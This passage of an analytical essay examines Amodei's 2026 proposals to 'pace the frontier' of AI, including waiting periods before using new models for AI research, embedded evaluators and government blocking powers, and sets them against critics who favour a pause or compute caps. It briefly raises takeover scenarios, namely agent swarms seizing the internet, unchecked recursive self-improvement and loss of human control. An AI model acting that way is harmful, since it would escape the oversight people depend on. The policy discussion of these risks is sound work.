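2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company accepts embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding.
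5. The law paces the frontier as a whole. Amodei sees promise in blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The speed limit is the most specific of these. Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the period much longer. AI companies have for years used models for mundane research tasks, such as writing code to filter data, and he doesn't want to ban that.

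This partly avoids the trigger problem, since the wait begins whenever a new model arrives, regardless of the United States' lead. But someone still has to decide when a model is significantly more capable, and a company could make many small improvements and claim that none counts.

Anthropic adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to better secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident forced the delay, and that Amodei said the company would extend it if necessary. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

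These are real steps, though Anthropic may give up little by taking them. Lifland's group estimated that the pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. One morning's rise is weak evidence that investors did not expect the measures to hurt the company much.

Amodei still refuses to pause, calling a stop to AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build it first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He told CBS in September that he also opposed a bill by Senator Sanders and Representative Casar that would ban superintelligence and punish offenders with up to 20 years in prison.

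He writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". This is a trigger of sorts, but he gives no numerical threshold and doesn't say what evidence would convince the company. The people judging that evidence would also be running a newly public company whose value depends on continuing to build AI.

Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while also "holding the line" on chip export controls. He supports three bills to restrain China, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

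### Has the sequence survived?

One could read the two essays as carrying out the original plan. In January Amodei wanted democracies to use the time gained from export controls to build AI more carefully, and pacing does that. On that reading, the United States would be starting to use a lead of about six months, although his example of a safety buffer assumed two years.

But the essays fit better with the view that Amodei still wants both a lead and restraint, and no longer wants to gain a large lead before slowing down. He would approach China now. As recently as June, he had presented cooperation mainly as an alliance of like-minded democracies behind export controls, which The Decoder called "Cold War logic in AI clothing".

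The danger seems likely to arrive before the lead does. In May Anthropic hoped that American models would be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. By September Amodei feared that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. A country can't wait until 2028 for a lead and then use it to prevent something that might happen in 2027. Slow political institutions add to the delay, and in June Amodei compared them to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a day to say hello to another tree.

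The United States can slow its own AI development and keep its lead only if controls slow China about as much. Suppose both countries start at the same speed, with the United States six months ahead. If American development slows by 20% and China's doesn't slow at all, the lead runs out after 30 months. If tighter controls slow China by 10%, the lead lasts five years, and if they slow China by 20%, it never runs out.

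The combination also makes a deal harder in one respect. Goldstein and Salib would have the United States stop holding back China's AI development in exchange for Chinese limits. Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety but would not offer to relax the controls, which rules out the most valuable concession the United States could make. He would have to rely instead on a shared fear of catastrophe, as in his earlier proposal for restraint on biological weapons.

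### A gift to China, or to Anthropic?

Opponents of any slowdown think Amodei's plan would let China win the race. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win by creating the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that the plan threatens America's chances of doing either. China already leads in open-weight models. People downloaded its Qwen models three billion times in six months, and Leavy expects their popularity in poorer countries to give China great leverage. American companies could not compete in open-weight models if every model needed an owner who could withdraw it, since nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

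That conflict is real, but download figures measure how widely Chinese models are used, not how close they are to the frontier. If the rules covered only the most capable systems, American companies could still publish weaker ones. Leavy's worry about superintelligence depends on how much of the American lead pacing would use up. A 14-day wait would use up little of it, but a wait of 60 to 90 days could use up most of it if China were not delayed too.

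Other critics suspect self-interest. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow down. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing, and that the regulations Anthropic supports all give it an advantage. Karpf also wants AI development to slow down, but thinks governments should force it to by making companies liable for the harm their products do.

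Karpf's most specific objection is to the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish the banks. Karpf thinks the evaluators would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. The comparison is a little unfair to METR, which takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free use of their models. METR also published the unwelcome finding that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration. But Anthropic could remove most of the supporting evidence, and METR had no power to make the company slow down.

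Part 2 partly meets this criticism, since the government could block dangerous models. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with the new law, and would let states pass stricter rules. A company that only wanted protection from competitors and lawsuits would be unlikely to ask for either. Strict rules could still favour a company that already follows most of them, whatever its motives.

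### Too little, too late?

Mowshowitz agrees with much of the proposed legislation but disagrees with Amodei's underlying theory that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks of AI very small. He accepts that this is largely true of today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's safety practices woefully inadequate for superintelligence. In his view, a race to the top does more harm than good, because leading it requires Anthropic to race towards superintelligence.

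Lifland welcomes the waiting period but wants a longer one. Amodei would have the law block models that become too capable without becoming safer, whereas Lifland prefers a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge whether a model is dangerous. A cap would also apply from the start, so nobody would have to recognise the right moment to begin restraint. But a fixed cap would restrain companies less and less as they found more efficient methods, so regulators would have to keep lowering it.

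### Pausing first and racing only if talks fail

Lifland and the AI Futures Project would put restraint before racing. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it was serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume development only if the talks failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to race to superintelligence regardless. Even then, American developers would go as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down.

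| | Race, then restrain | Amodei, November 2026 | Lifland, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When do limits on American AI begin? | Once the lead is large enough | Now, as pacing | Now, as a pause |
| When does bargaining with China begin? | After the lead is secure | Now, with export controls in place | During the pause |
| What if China refuses? | Keep the lead or set terms | Continue pacing and competing | Resume slowly and try to slow China |

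A government that negotiated first would not have to decide when its lead was large enough, but it would have to decide when talks had failed. If the United States stopped completely and China advanced at full American speed, a six-month lead would last six months. A government that wanted to keep two months in reserve would have four months to reach an agreement. Negotiators at the Washington naval conference reached one in about three months, but the agreement on missiles in Europe took eight years. China could also gain by prolonging the talks while its developers caught up.

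American companies' desire for profit makes it hard to stop racing, but it would also make the threat to resume believable, so Chinese leaders could not safely assume that the pause would continue without a deal. A pause would also be a more convincing signal than a speech, because the United States would be giving something up. But it would be a riskier opening than the American one in 1921, because Hughes offered to scrap ships only if Britain and Japan scrapped theirs too.

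People who would seek limits first and people who would race first disagree about which mistake is worse. The United States may lose its lead if it stops racing too early, though with nine times China's compute it might win the lead back, whereas people may lose control of AI for good if it stops too late. Amodei could answer that a lead might be just as impossible to recover once recursive self-improvement is under way. His answer is strongest if China would keep racing during an American pause, but nobody knows whether it would, because the United States has never tried one.

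The Trump administration, which answered calls for a slowdown with a voluntary accord, is unlikely to order a pause. This is an obstacle for Lifland, but racing first also requires an American government to restrain its own companies eventually. Starting with restraint would show almost at once whether a government was willing to do that, whereas racing first would leave this unknown until the country had built its lead.
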